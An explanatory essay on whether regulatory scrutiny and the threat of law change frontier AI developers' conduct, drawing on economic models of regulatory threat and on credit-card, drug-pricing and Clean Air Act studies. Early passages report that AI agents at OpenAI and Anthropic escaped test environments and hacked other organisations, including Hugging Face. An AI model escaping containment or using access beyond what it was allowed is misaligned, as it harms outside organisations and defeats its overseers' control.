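# Does regulatory scrutiny change how frontier AI developers behave before formal rules exist?

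## What counts as scrutiny, and which AI rules already exist?

Companies often change their behavior when a public authority takes an interest in them, sometimes well before any rule requires it. Researchers have measured such changes in antitrust, environmental and financial enforcement, where agencies have threatened, inspected and investigated companies for decades. But the first laws written for the companies that build the most capable AI models are only a year or two old, and several governments have none.

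Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the European Commission, the European Union's executive, was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. If both companies tighten how they contain their agents before the Commission decides anything, we would not know whether the prospect of a case caused the change or whether they would have made it anyway, out of embarrassment or because customers asked. We also would not know whether the new precautions would outlast the Commission's interest.

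### Terms

Scrutiny means any attention from a public authority, or from an evaluator acting with a company's consent, that could harm the company. Such harm includes fines, legal bills, delayed product launches and published accounts of failed tests. A regulator's letter asking for documents counts as scrutiny, but a hostile newspaper article doesn't, even though it can prompt such a letter. Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

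Deterrence is holding back from an action for fear of the consequences. Specific deterrence is the effect of enforcement on the company it targets, as when a refinery penalized for a spill replaces its valves. General deterrence is the effect on other companies that see the enforcement, as when a second refinery reads about the case and replaces its valves too. Scrutiny can also change behavior without deterring anyone. An investigator's question may alert a manager to a problem that nobody had noticed, and the manager may fix it without being motivated by fear of a penalty. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company changed its behavior for this reason or because it was deterred.

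A regulatory threat is a perceived chance that a new rule or an enforcement action will follow. For example, a proposed second version of New York's AI safety law would introduce independent audits and possibly limits on computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026). Because the threat depends on perception, a bill that nobody in the industry expects to pass is a weak threat, even if its terms are strict.

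A pending investigation is an undecided inquiry or lawsuit that has begun or is visibly about to begin. An example is a competition authority's open case over a supermarket chain's contracts. Unlike a bill, a pending investigation targets a specific company and practice.

Monitoring is credible when a company expects it to be accurate, hard to predict or avoid, and followed by consequences. An example is a smokestack sensor that sends hourly readings to an agency that can fine the company. An inspection announced a month ahead isn't credible monitoring, because the plant can cut its emissions just for that day.

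Informal oversight is testing or inspection by a body that cannot compel access or impose penalties. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, tests AI models before release with the developers' agreement.

### Where AI law stands in December 2026

Companies face different uncertainties at each stage of regulation. Before a rule exists, a company has to guess whether lawmakers will write one and what it will require. When a rule exists but no authority has enforced it, the company knows the text but has to guess whether anyone will enforce it. Once an authority enforces the rule, the company can see what happened to others. Evidence that companies fear a possible law is therefore poor evidence of how they treat a law backed by fines, and vice versa.

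| Jurisdiction | Rule for frontier developers | Binding from | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; information requests sent |
| California | SB 53 | January 2026 | In force, with implementation at an early stage |
| New York | RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Signed but not yet binding; registration open |
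| Illinois | SB 315 | 2027 | Enacted but not yet binding |
| United States (federal) | No comprehensive statute | – | Dozens of bills |
| United Kingdom | No statute specific to frontier AI | – | Testing by agreement with developers |

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The first eight bans on particular practices, including social scoring, took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, matter most for frontier developers. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), these rules require every provider to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. They also require providers of the most advanced models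 to address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that these duties applied from 2 August 2025 but the Commission's powers to enforce them against providers began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, order corrections and impose fines. The year between those two dates is a nearly pure case of a binding rule with no enforcer.

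Europe's position since August is harder to classify. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By early December the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information but had opened no formal proceedings against either. Enforcement has therefore begun, but other developers have no decision to learn from yet. Capacity is also limited, with 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post, which falls short of credible monitoring.

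California's SB 53 is the oldest American statute aimed at frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy, and it took effect in January 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, summarises the California, New York and Illinois laws as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when they appear.

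Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and a team led from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), treats implementation as just beginning. It discusses choices such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how the state should sort incident reports. It is unclear whether California has penalised anyone under the law. Until it visibly does, SB 53 fits best among rules without an enforcement record.

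Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. A later bill repealed and replaced that version, according to the text that the New York State Senate publishes. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The State Senate's official listing, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

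New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The law is not yet binding, but the state has been preparing to enforce it. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A developer that rewrites its safety framework this month may already be responding to the law.

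Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of bills, Bullis (2026) reported in September in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

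President Trump had already ordered federal agencies, on 11 December 2025, to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A developer in California therefore faces both a threat of stricter federal rules and a fair chance that the state rules it already obeys will disappear. Regulation is uncertain in Europe too, where the EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for certain high-risk uses until December 2027.

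The United Kingdom has no statute for frontier AI either, and relies on the AI Security Institute's agreements with developers.

"Before formal rules exist" therefore describes only some places and some conduct. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer their models on the European market, even if they are based in London or Texas, so place matters less than conduct. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers its narrow scope a mistake. The AI Act exempts research activities, and lawyers dispute whether that exemption covers a developer's internal testing. A company's internal use of a model before release is still the least regulated part of its work.

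A voluntary practice can also become a legal requirement without the practice itself changing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some of it into law. No AI-specific law required large developers in California to publish such a framework in 2025, but they are legally required to do so in 2026. Counting frameworks from both years as evidence of self-restraint would therefore mix voluntary commitments with legal compliance.

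Older privacy, competition and consumer protection laws also apply to AI companies in all these jurisdictions, and authorities have enforced them for years. An AI developer can therefore face an investigation under one of these laws for conduct that no AI-specific rule covers.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing a company before and after scrutiny begins is an unreliable way to measure the effect of scrutiny, for two main reasons.

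Agencies tend to scrutinize companies where the risk looks highest, often just after something has gone wrong. A company at its worst moment will probably look better a year later whatever the agency does, because part of any terrible year is bad luck. By contrast, companies that join voluntary schemes may be the ones that already behave well, so their good conduct afterwards is weak evidence that the promise changed their behavior.

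Other things also change at the same time. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Commission's powers began on 2 August, news of the Senate draft came in September and New York opened its register in November. If OpenAI's test environments are harder to escape in December than in June, any of those events could be the cause. So could press coverage, the risk of lawsuits or the breach itself, which gave engineers a reason to fix the problem even without a regulator. Competition can also hide an effect of scrutiny. A developer racing a rival may cut its testing from eight weeks to six when, without scrutiny, it would have cut to three. The simple comparison would then suggest that scrutiny made things worse.

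Difference-in-differences is the standard remedy. It compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group. Suppose an agency begins surprise inspections of chemical plants in one county and leaves the neighbouring county alone (the numbers are invented):

| | Spills in the year before | Spills in the year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
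| Inspected county | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Neighbouring county | 18 | 15 | −3 |

In the neighboring county, which had no inspections, spills fell by 3, perhaps because of better equipment or lower output. Subtracting that change from the inspected county's gives −8 − (−3) = −5, an estimate of 5 spills prevented rather than the 8 from the simple comparison. The two counties can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without inspections both would have changed by the same amount, leaving the inspected county with 17 spills. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, but they can't observe how many spills the inspected county would have had without inspections.

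The assumption can fail in ways that matter a good deal for AI:

- The agency picked the county because of a freak year. If its normal figure is 16, spills would have dropped back to 16 unaided, and to 13 with the general decline of 3. The inspections then prevented 1 spill, and the method reports 5.
- The neighbours took fright. If their 3 fewer spills came from fear of being next, general deterrence has contaminated the comparison group. The true effect on the inspected county is 8, and the method again reports 5.
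- The plants saw it coming. If they had already cut spills from 24 to 20 when rumours of inspections spread, the "before" figure contains part of the effect, and the method misses those 4 spills.

Frontier AI developers are few, sell in the same markets and track the same legislation, often while lobbying on it. When the European Commission writes to two of them, the rest find out within days, so there is almost no unaffected group to compare them with. When legislators debate a law for a year or more before it binds, there is hardly a clean baseline period either. It is sometimes possible to compare models within one company. If precautions increased for released models, which the AI Act covers, and stayed the same for internal research models, which it may not cover, the law would be a plausible cause. But the same staff and tools often serve both, so the law could also change how the company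 handles its internal models.

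## Why would a company restrain itself before the law requires it?

Economists usually explain obedience to law by comparing costs. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this gives a simple rule. The company obeys if

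probability of punishment × penalty > gain from the offense

Suppose a factory saves $2 million by dumping waste into a river instead of hauling it away, and the fine for dumping is $10 million. If the managers think they have a 15% chance of paying the fine, dumping costs them $1.5 million on average, so they dump. If they think the chance is 25%, dumping costs them $2.5 million on average, so they haul the waste away.

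On this rule, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of paying it. But a fine can't exceed what the offender owns, which limits how far a large penalty can make up for weak detection (Polinsky and Shavell, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, 2005). Becker also noted that people with judicial experience tend to think the chance of punishment matters more than its severity, though no prominent theory of the time explained why.

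Companies sometimes restrain themselves even when no rule exists, although the formula predicts no restraint because there is no offense to punish. One explanation is that they hope to prevent a rule from being written.

### A threat that responds to conduct

Erfle and McMillan (1990) developed this explanation in a study of oil companies during the 1979 oil crisis. They modeled a company's value as an average of its profits with and without regulation, weighted by the chance of regulation, according to Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*. Glazer and McMillan (1992), in *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat*, applied the idea to a monopolist choosing its price. With the cost of restraint written separately, the company's value is

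V(x) = (1 − p(x))U + p(x)R − c(x)

Here x is the amount of restraint, which could be a lower price, less pollution or extra weeks of testing before an AI model goes on sale. U is the company's value without regulation, R is its value with regulation, p(x) is the chance of regulation and c(x) is the cost of the restraint.

Suppose a company is worth 100 without regulation and 60 with it (the numbers are invented). If the chance of regulation is 0.5 whatever the company does, its value drops from 100 to 80 as soon as the threat appears. But restraint would cost money without lowering the chance of regulation, so the company's best choice is no restraint. Economists call this an exogenous threat, and it can make shareholders much poorer without changing what the company does.

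A threat is endogenous if its probability depends on how companies behave, so that restraint can lower it. Suppose that with x units of restraint, the probability of regulation is p = 0.5 − 0.05x and the restraint costs the company c = x²/4. Regulation would cost the company 40, so each unit of restraint saves an expected 2 by cutting that probability by 5 percentage points. The company's value is then 80 + 2x − x²/4. Each unit costs more than the last, and at x = 4 slightly more restraint would cost as much as it saves. The company stops there, with the probability of regulation down to 0.3 and its value up from 80 to 84.

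| Chance of regulation | Best x | Resulting chance | Company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no threat) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 (exogenous) | 0 | 0.5 | 80 |
| 0.5 − 0.05x | 4 | 0.3 | 84 |
| 0.5 − 0.025x | 2 | 0.45 | 81 |
| 0.7 − 0.025x | 2 | 0.65 | 73 |

Halving the slope of p, from 0.05 to 0.025, halves the restraint. Regulation is more likely in the last row than in the third, yet the company restrains itself half as much because its conduct has less effect on whether regulation happens. Stango reports that Glazer and McMillan also found that companies may even raise prices if regulation becomes more likely but depends less on their prices.

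Becker's rule also depends on how much a company's conduct changes its chance of being punished. Only the size of the probability seems to matter in his rule because a factory that hauls its waste away pays no fine, so a polluting factory's whole risk of a fine comes from its conduct. If inspectors fined clean factories as often as dirty ones, the fines would deter nobody, however large they were.

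Sometimes lawmakers set a clear target instead. Suppose they will certainly regulate if x is below 5 and won't otherwise. The company then chooses exactly 5, which costs it 6.25 and saves it 40. It would meet any target up to about 12.6. Above that, meeting the target would cost more than regulation, so the company does nothing and waits for the law.

### Why the chance of regulation might depend on conduct

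*Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information* (Saglam, 2018) explains how Glazer and McMillan derived p from the choices of legislators. Drafting and promoting a bill takes a legislator an amount K of time and effort. Regulation is worth B to each legislator, whoever introduces the bill, so every legislator would prefer a colleague to do the work. B shrinks as the company behaves better.

In equilibrium, each legislator is indifferent between acting, which yields B − K, and waiting, which yields B times the chance that someone else acts, so the chance that nobody else acts is K/B. With two legislators deciding independently, the chance of no bill is (K/B)². If K is half of B, the probability of regulation is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the company cuts its price until K is 80% of B, the probability drops to 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. For N legislators the formula is 1 − (K/B)^(N/(N−1)), so a larger legislature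 is somewhat less likely to act, because each member has more colleagues who might act instead.

The model assumes that any bill a legislator introduces becomes law, which leaves out the hardest step. Dozens of AI bills in Congress have not produced a comprehensive statute, which suggests that introducing a bill raises p much less than the model assumes. Still, the model offers a reason why p would depend on a company's conduct. Politicians have limited time, and they have less reason to spend it on a bill when the company looks less harmful.

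Saglam assumes that the company knows its own costs and the legislators don't, which matters for any technical industry. In his simulations the company still always holds its price down under threat, and inefficient companies do so more than efficient ones. A very inefficient company may charge less under the threat than a regulator would allow. The regulator in this model sets high prices for companies that report high costs, so that low-cost companies gain less by exaggerating theirs.

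A company may also move early because it expects a law whatever it does, and a gradual change is cheaper than a rushed one. In the example, suppose the chance of regulation is fixed at 0.5, but each unit of early restraint raises the company's value under regulation by 1. The best x is then 1, and it rises to 2 if the law becomes certain. So as a law becomes inevitable, companies should prepare more for it but stop restraining themselves to prevent it. A developer that rewrites its safety framework weeks before New York's RAISE Act takes effect is more likely to be preparing for the law than trying to prevent it.

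Some companies restrain themselves to influence what the regulator believes about compliance costs. Saglam summarizes a model by Heyes (2005) in which companies with high compliance costs use self-regulation to reveal those costs and obtain milder rules. In a model by Denicolò (2008), the company that can comply most cheaply does more than the law requires, to persuade the regulator that strict standards are affordable. It wants strict standards because its rival would find them harder to meet. An AI company that publishes an expensive safety procedure and then asks for a law requiring it could have this motive, or could sincerely think the procedure necessary, and the published procedure would look the same either way.

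### Why companies leave the restraint to each other

A law usually covers a whole industry, so one company's restraint also protects its competitors. Suppose four identical companies face the threat in the example, and p falls by 0.05 for each unit of their *average* restraint. A company that adds one unit on its own raises the average by only a quarter of a unit, so it pays the full cost for a quarter of the reduction in risk and stops at x = 1. All four do the same and end up worth 81.75 each, when they would be worth 84 each if they all chose x = 4.

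An informal agreement to choose 4 would be fragile. If one company quietly dropped to 1, its value would rise to 86.25, while the other three would each fall to 82.5. A company would also lose value by being the only responsible one. If it chose 4 while the others stayed at 1, its value would fall from 81.75 to 79.5, and its competitors would each rise to 83.25.

The average may not be what lawmakers react to, though. A scandal at one company can produce a law for all of them, in which case the least careful company sets the risk. Or lawmakers may be satisfied if one prominent company shows that the industry can behave well. The same numbers then give quite different results:

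| Lawmakers react to | What the four companies choose | Value of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average | 1 each | 81.75 |
| The least restrained company | The same level, anywhere from 0 to 4 | 80 to 84 |
| The most restrained company | 4 for one company, 0 for the others | 84 for that company, 88 for the others |

If the risk depends on the least restrained company, no company gains by doing more than the others, or by doing less up to a level of 4, so the industry can get stuck at 0. An agreement helps a lot in this case because each company wants to keep it if the others do. This case may fit frontier AI best, since a breach by one developer's agents can make lawmakers suspicious of every developer. If so, careful developers can't do much about the threat when one careless competitor refuses to join them.

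Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, studied a market in which the most open company often matters most. Two companies compete for an investor's money, and each decides how accurately to report its prospects. The regulator can impose full disclosure, but investors eventually pay the cost. The threat of regulation is therefore credible only if full disclosure would benefit investors more than it costs them.

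Suppose that full disclosure would raise the investor's return on 100 from 6 to 9 and that regulation would cost 2. The threat of regulation is credible because the gain of 3 exceeds the cost. But if companies disclose enough on their own to raise the return to 7, regulation would add only 2 more, which just equals its cost, so the regulator has no reason to act. The companies can stop there, even though investors would prefer more information. Companies have to disclose more to avoid regulation when it costs less. If it cost only 0.5, they would have to raise the return to 8.5.

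Suijs and Wielhouwer found that companies mostly disclose just enough to deter regulation in this way. The exception is when each company has at least an even chance of success. One of them may then disclose everything, because its report will probably be good and attract all of the investors' money. Investors can end up better off than under regulation, since they get more information than is needed to deter the regulator and don't pay for enforcement. When failure is more likely than success, disclosure tends to drive investors away, so the company that discloses less does better. Each company would then prefer that the other disclose more, and it's possible that neither will volunteer.

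Attempts at self-regulation have sometimes failed. In 2007 Harvey Pitt, a former head of the US securities regulator, warned that "Regulation of hedge funds is on the horizon" and urged the funds to regulate themselves first. The funds didn't become open enough, and both the United States and Europe passed laws covering them. A Dutch regulator tried to help real estate funds agree on common disclosure rules, requiring at least 75% of them to take part. Some funds were keener than others, and after five years they still had no overall agreement. These cases are consistent with free-riding, but they don't prove it. The funds may simply have valued secrecy more than avoiding the laws.

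### When self-restraint leaves everyone better off

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, showed that companies can gain by heading off a law without the people who wanted the law losing. In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organizing politically. If they do, they and the companies compete for influence over a mandatory standard.

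Suppose a mandatory standard is worth 10 to consumers, and organizing to get it costs them 4, for a net gain of 6. The standard would cost the companies 12, including their own lobbying. If the companies voluntarily make cuts that are worth 7 to consumers and cost the companies 6, the standard would add only 3 more, which is less than the 4 it costs consumers to organize. Consumers end up with 7 instead of 6, and companies lose 6 instead of 12. Suijs and Wielhouwer attribute the social benefit in this model to the money both sides save by not trying to influence policy.

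The result holds only if organizing costs consumers less than 10 and the voluntary cuts cost the companies less than the standard and the lobbying combined. If organizing cost 10 or more, consumers would never do it, and the companies could safely do nothing. If it cost almost nothing, the companies would have to offer nearly the full 10.

A less obvious condition is that the voluntary cuts must not weaken consumers' position if they organize later. Suppose that after companies make cuts worth 3, legislators see the problem as half solved and would settle for a standard worth 7 in total instead of 10. Organizing would then gain consumers 4 and cost them 4, so they don't bother. They end up with 3, instead of the 6 (10 minus 4) they would have had if the companies had done nothing. The people harmed must also be the ones deciding whether to organize, because a deal that satisfies a company's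 customers may do nothing for people living downstream of its factory.

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, added time and boycotts. When a regulator is active, companies in their model restrain themselves to pre-empt regulation, and activists boycott them to make regulation more likely. According to the paper, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. If the harm grows while everyone waits, the delay could outweigh the savings.

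### Does modest self-regulation weaken demand for law?

The models in which companies restrain themselves to head off a law all assume that restraint makes the law less likely. But restraint might make a law more likely if people see voluntary measures as an admission of guilt, or as proof that a stricter rule would be easy to meet. The company's best choice would then be to do nothing, or to keep any restraint hidden.

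In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test whether companies' voluntary environmental programs reduce support for stricter government regulation. The participants were American voters, government officials, and environmental activists recruited with help from Audubon, a bird conservation group. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The result is most striking for the officials and activists, who follow policy more closely than voters and might have been expected to see through a small concession.

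The effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined. A single responsible company may therefore get little political credit, so an AI developer's own good conduct may not be enough to hold off a law. Suijs and Wielhouwer, by contrast, argue in one of their policy suggestions that signing up a few market leaders can be enough. The two findings concern different problems. Investors can use one company's disclosure to choose better between two companies, but a river stays dirty if only one of the factories along it cleans up.

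Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies in which announced changes in corporate practices could increase, rather than reduce, public support for legislation requiring those practices. The effect differed with people's politics. One possible reason for the increase is that a company's announcement alerts people to a problem they hadn't thought needed a law.

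So it isn't settled whether the effect is positive or negative, at least among ordinary voters. Both teams measured opinions, and a slight drop in a voter's support for a law may not affect whether it passes. A company's decision to restrain itself depends on whether it *believes* that restraint lowers p. The experiments with officials come closest to supporting that belief.

### What the theory predicts

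Economists have looked for signs of such restraint in drug prices, credit card rates and releases of toxic chemicals. The theory predicts several patterns they can check.

Visible and vulnerable companies can be expected to restrain themselves most. A famous company's conduct has more influence on lawmakers, so its p has a steeper slope. A vulnerable company has more to lose: if regulation would cut the company in the first example to 20 instead of 60, its best x would be 8 instead of 4. Comparing companies helps separate the effect of scrutiny from general trends, such as falling costs, that affect the whole industry. The comparison isn't conclusive, since large, famous companies differ from small ones in many other ways.

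One company's restraint should benefit its competitors too. When one of the four companies in the example raises its restraint from 1 to 4, the others each gain 1.5 without doing anything. Stango points out that this can be tested on the stock market, where one company's concession should help its rivals' share prices more during a threat than at other times. The test can miss a real effect if investors already expected the concession, because prices then won't move when it comes.

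The theory also implies that concessions will be small and public. A company gains nothing by going past the point where the law stops being worthwhile for its supporters, and lawmakers can only react to what they notice. If a published safety policy and better security on an internal server cost an AI developer the same, only the policy lowers p. The theory therefore predicts that developers trying to head off a law will publish frameworks and sign pledges more readily than they will delay a profitable model. Regulatory threat would not easily explain why a developer delayed such a model at great expense without telling anyone.

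Finally, restraint should fall when the threat of regulation does. In the model, it falls to zero once conduct no longer affects the chance of regulation, whether because lawmakers have lost interest or have decided to pass the law. How fast it falls should depend on the kind of restraint. A company can raise its prices again within days, and an AI developer can cut the testing time for its next model, but a company saves little by removing a factory filter it has already paid for.

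## Do companies change course when a law is only threatened?

American credit card companies had almost no warning that the government might cap their interest rates. On 11 November 1991 President George H. W. Bush remarked at a dinner that he would "like to see credit card rates down". Within two days the Senate voted 74–19 for a cap of 14%, when the largest card issuers were charging 19.8%. Eleven bills to cap rates had died in committee in 1986 and 1987, so the industry had good reason to feel safe. Stango searched major newspapers for articles that mentioned both Bush and credit cards, and found none from 1 to 11 November and 140 from the rest of the month.

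This episode is unusually good evidence because it came as a surprise. Issuers couldn't have lowered their rates in anticipation, so their earlier rates show how they behaved without a serious threat.

The threat soon weakened. Banks lobbied the House of Representatives, the White House retracted the remark, and by 19 November the House looked unlikely to pass a cap. But many members of Congress backed proposals to study the market and reconsider a cap after 12 or 18 months, which gave issuers a reason to cut rates in the meantime. Stango dates the end of the threat to late April 1992, by which time the press was describing the chance of a cap as small.

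### Price caps that never came

Investors took the threat of a cap seriously. Shares in the largest card issuers fell by 10.6% over eleven trading days, while the whole stock market fell by 3.9%. After a standard adjustment for the market's fall, Stango attributes a 5.4% drop specifically to the issuers. This figure may be too low, because newspapers also blamed the market's fall on the cap, which people feared would make banks ration credit. Cards made up only about a tenth of these companies' assets, so even a 5.4% drop implies that investors expected a heavy loss on cards. But share prices would also have fallen under an exogenous threat, which gives companies no reason to restrain themselves.

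Card rates did fall, after hardly moving for years. The national average dropped by about half a percentage point within a year and about two points within three years. Stango found that between 1990 and 1992, the 20 largest issuers in a group of nearly 200 cut their rates by 0.5 to 1.3 points more than the rest. The model in the previous section predicts this, since politicians were complaining almost entirely about the large issuers.

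Competition could also explain this pattern. AT&T and other newcomers had entered the market with offers such as a card that would never carry an annual fee, and they competed mainly with the largest issuers. Banks were also getting better at charging different customers different rates. The 1992 figures run from year-end to year-end, so they include eight months after the threat had passed. Stango warns against attributing the whole fall in rates to the threat.

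Share prices provide a better test, because a rate cut would normally help competitors only if it made a cap less likely. Stango measured how shares moved, beyond what the general market would explain, in the eleven trading days around each announced rate cut:

| | Cuts during the threat (3) | Cuts at other times (13) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company that cut its rates | +11.6% | +0.6% |
| Its competitors | +4.4% | −1.0% |

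AT&T's arrival can't easily explain why competitors gained. The gains also fit the threat model. During the threat, bigger cuts helped competitors more, and the issuers that had lost most in November tended to recover most.

Only three cuts fall in the threat period, so unrelated good news in the same weeks could produce similar numbers. Stango had to leave out two other cuts because they came too soon after Bush's remark to separate their effect from the threat's. Moving the cutoff by one day, to count cuts that Banc One announced on 28 April, makes the gains smaller and statistically weaker.

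Erfle and McMillan, whose threat model the previous section described, had already found something similar in the oil market of the late 1970s, as Ellison and Wolfram (2006) summarize in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*. When television news covered the oil price shock heavily, large American oil companies held down the price of home heating oil relative to the price of the oil they sold to electric utilities. Voters buy heating oil, and few know what a utility pays for fuel. Comparing two products from the same company rules out many other explanations, but changing prices may have caused the heavy news coverage.

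Ellison and Wolfram studied drug prices during President Clinton's attempt to reform American health care. In 1990 Merck had promised not to raise its prices faster than inflation, and no other major drug company had joined it. In January 1993 Hillary Clinton took charge of a task force on reform, and leaks in the spring suggested that it would recommend price controls. By one measure, drug company shares fell by more than 40% relative to the market over the year in which the plan took shape. By March nine companies had made Merck's promise, and twelve more did so later in the year.

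The companies understood that each would be tempted to leave the restraint to the others. More than 20 companies made up three quarters of the market, so no single company could do much about the threat. In March the industry's trade association asked the US Justice Department for an antitrust exemption so that it could enforce the pledge, with independent audits and a policy for companies that broke it. The department refused on 1 October.

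By then drug companies were coordinating their prices anyway. Ellison and Wolfram tracked the list prices of 106 top-selling drugs. In the six months to October 1993, 82 of the 162 price changes were increases of almost exactly 4.2%. Earlier increases had more often clustered at round numbers such as 5%.

A figure of 4.2% is strange for a promise to match inflation, because consumer price inflation hadn't been above 4.0% since July 1991. The only match Ellison and Wolfram found was the 1992 rise in drug manufacturers' own prices, which the association's president had mentioned in a speech that March. If that was the source, the companies were promising to raise prices no faster than they had the year before.

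The restraint was also clearer in public prices than in the prices customers paid. Drug companies publish list prices, but large buyers negotiate discounts in private. In Ellison and Wolfram's data on actual antibiotic prices, the coordination was much fainter. Price changes were slightly more uniform than in the six months before, but the difference could easily be chance. Ellison and Wolfram think the coordination had some effect on actual prices, but they say companies may have mostly wanted to look restrained. This fits the prediction that companies make concessions where politicians can see them.

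The study used two measures of how vulnerable each company was. One was the share of its sales from drugs used mainly by the elderly, because Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, would have given the government an easy way to control those prices. The other was the number of years left on its patents, because a company with long patents had more future profit to protect. Companies with many elderly customers were more likely to raise prices by 4.2%, though the result is only significant at the 10% level. A year earlier, the same companies had tended to raise prices by more than that. Companies with long patents were no more likely to choose a 4.2% increase, but they increased their political donations more than others did. Some companies may have donated instead of limiting their price increases.

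Politics probably explains only a small part of the slowdown in drug price inflation in 1993 and 1994. Differences in companies' political exposure account for about 10 to 15% of it. This is a lower bound, since even the least exposed companies may have limited their price rises a little. But health insurers were also bargaining harder in those years, which would have slowed price rises without any threat of a law.

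The health plan that Clinton sent to Congress in September 1993 contained no price controls, and Congress shelved it a year later. Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the most affected drug companies raised prices faster afterwards, and credit card rates also stayed low after 1992. These findings don't fit the simple model, in which restraint ends when the threat does.

The price data fit two explanations. One is that the threat never quite went away. In February 1993, shares of three specialist card companies fell an average of 11% in a day on a rumor that Clinton might cap card rates. They recovered fully the next day, when the White House denied it. The other explanation is that the threat had never been the main reason for the lower prices, in which case companies had little restraint to undo.

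Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their model of voluntary pollution cuts on US data on toxic chemical releases. The model predicts larger cuts where people can more easily organize to demand a law, and they used conservation group membership in each state as a proxy for how easily people could organize. Releases fell more in states with more members. But a state with many conservationists probably also has stricter inspectors and more factory managers who dislike pollution, so releases might have fallen faster there even if nobody had expected a new law.

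### Investments made before the law arrives

Power plants last for decades, so anyone who builds one has to guess what the law will require long after it opens. In *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994*, Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021) used records of nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the United States to study how those guesses changed.

The Clean Air Act of 1963 gave the federal government its first authority to control air pollution, but federal officials opened only five proceedings under it, over sites such as pulp mills and an open burning dump. A 1967 law asked the states to write plans for cleaner air. By 1970, 21 states had submitted plans, and the federal government had approved none of them. Federal air pollution law was therefore barely enforced for most of the 1960s. The much stricter Clean Air Act of 1970, which took effect in 1972, set national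 air quality standards, and regulators put pressure on plants in counties that failed to meet them.

Clay and colleagues compared the productivity of coal plants in the failing counties with that of plants elsewhere. Productivity here means the electricity a plant gets from its fuel, labor and equipment. Being in a failing county reduced productivity by 20% at plants built before 1963 but had no effect at plants built from 1963 to 1971. Utilities had built these newer plants with taller smokestacks, and were more likely to burn cleaner coal in them, to install pollution controls and to put them far from pollution monitors.

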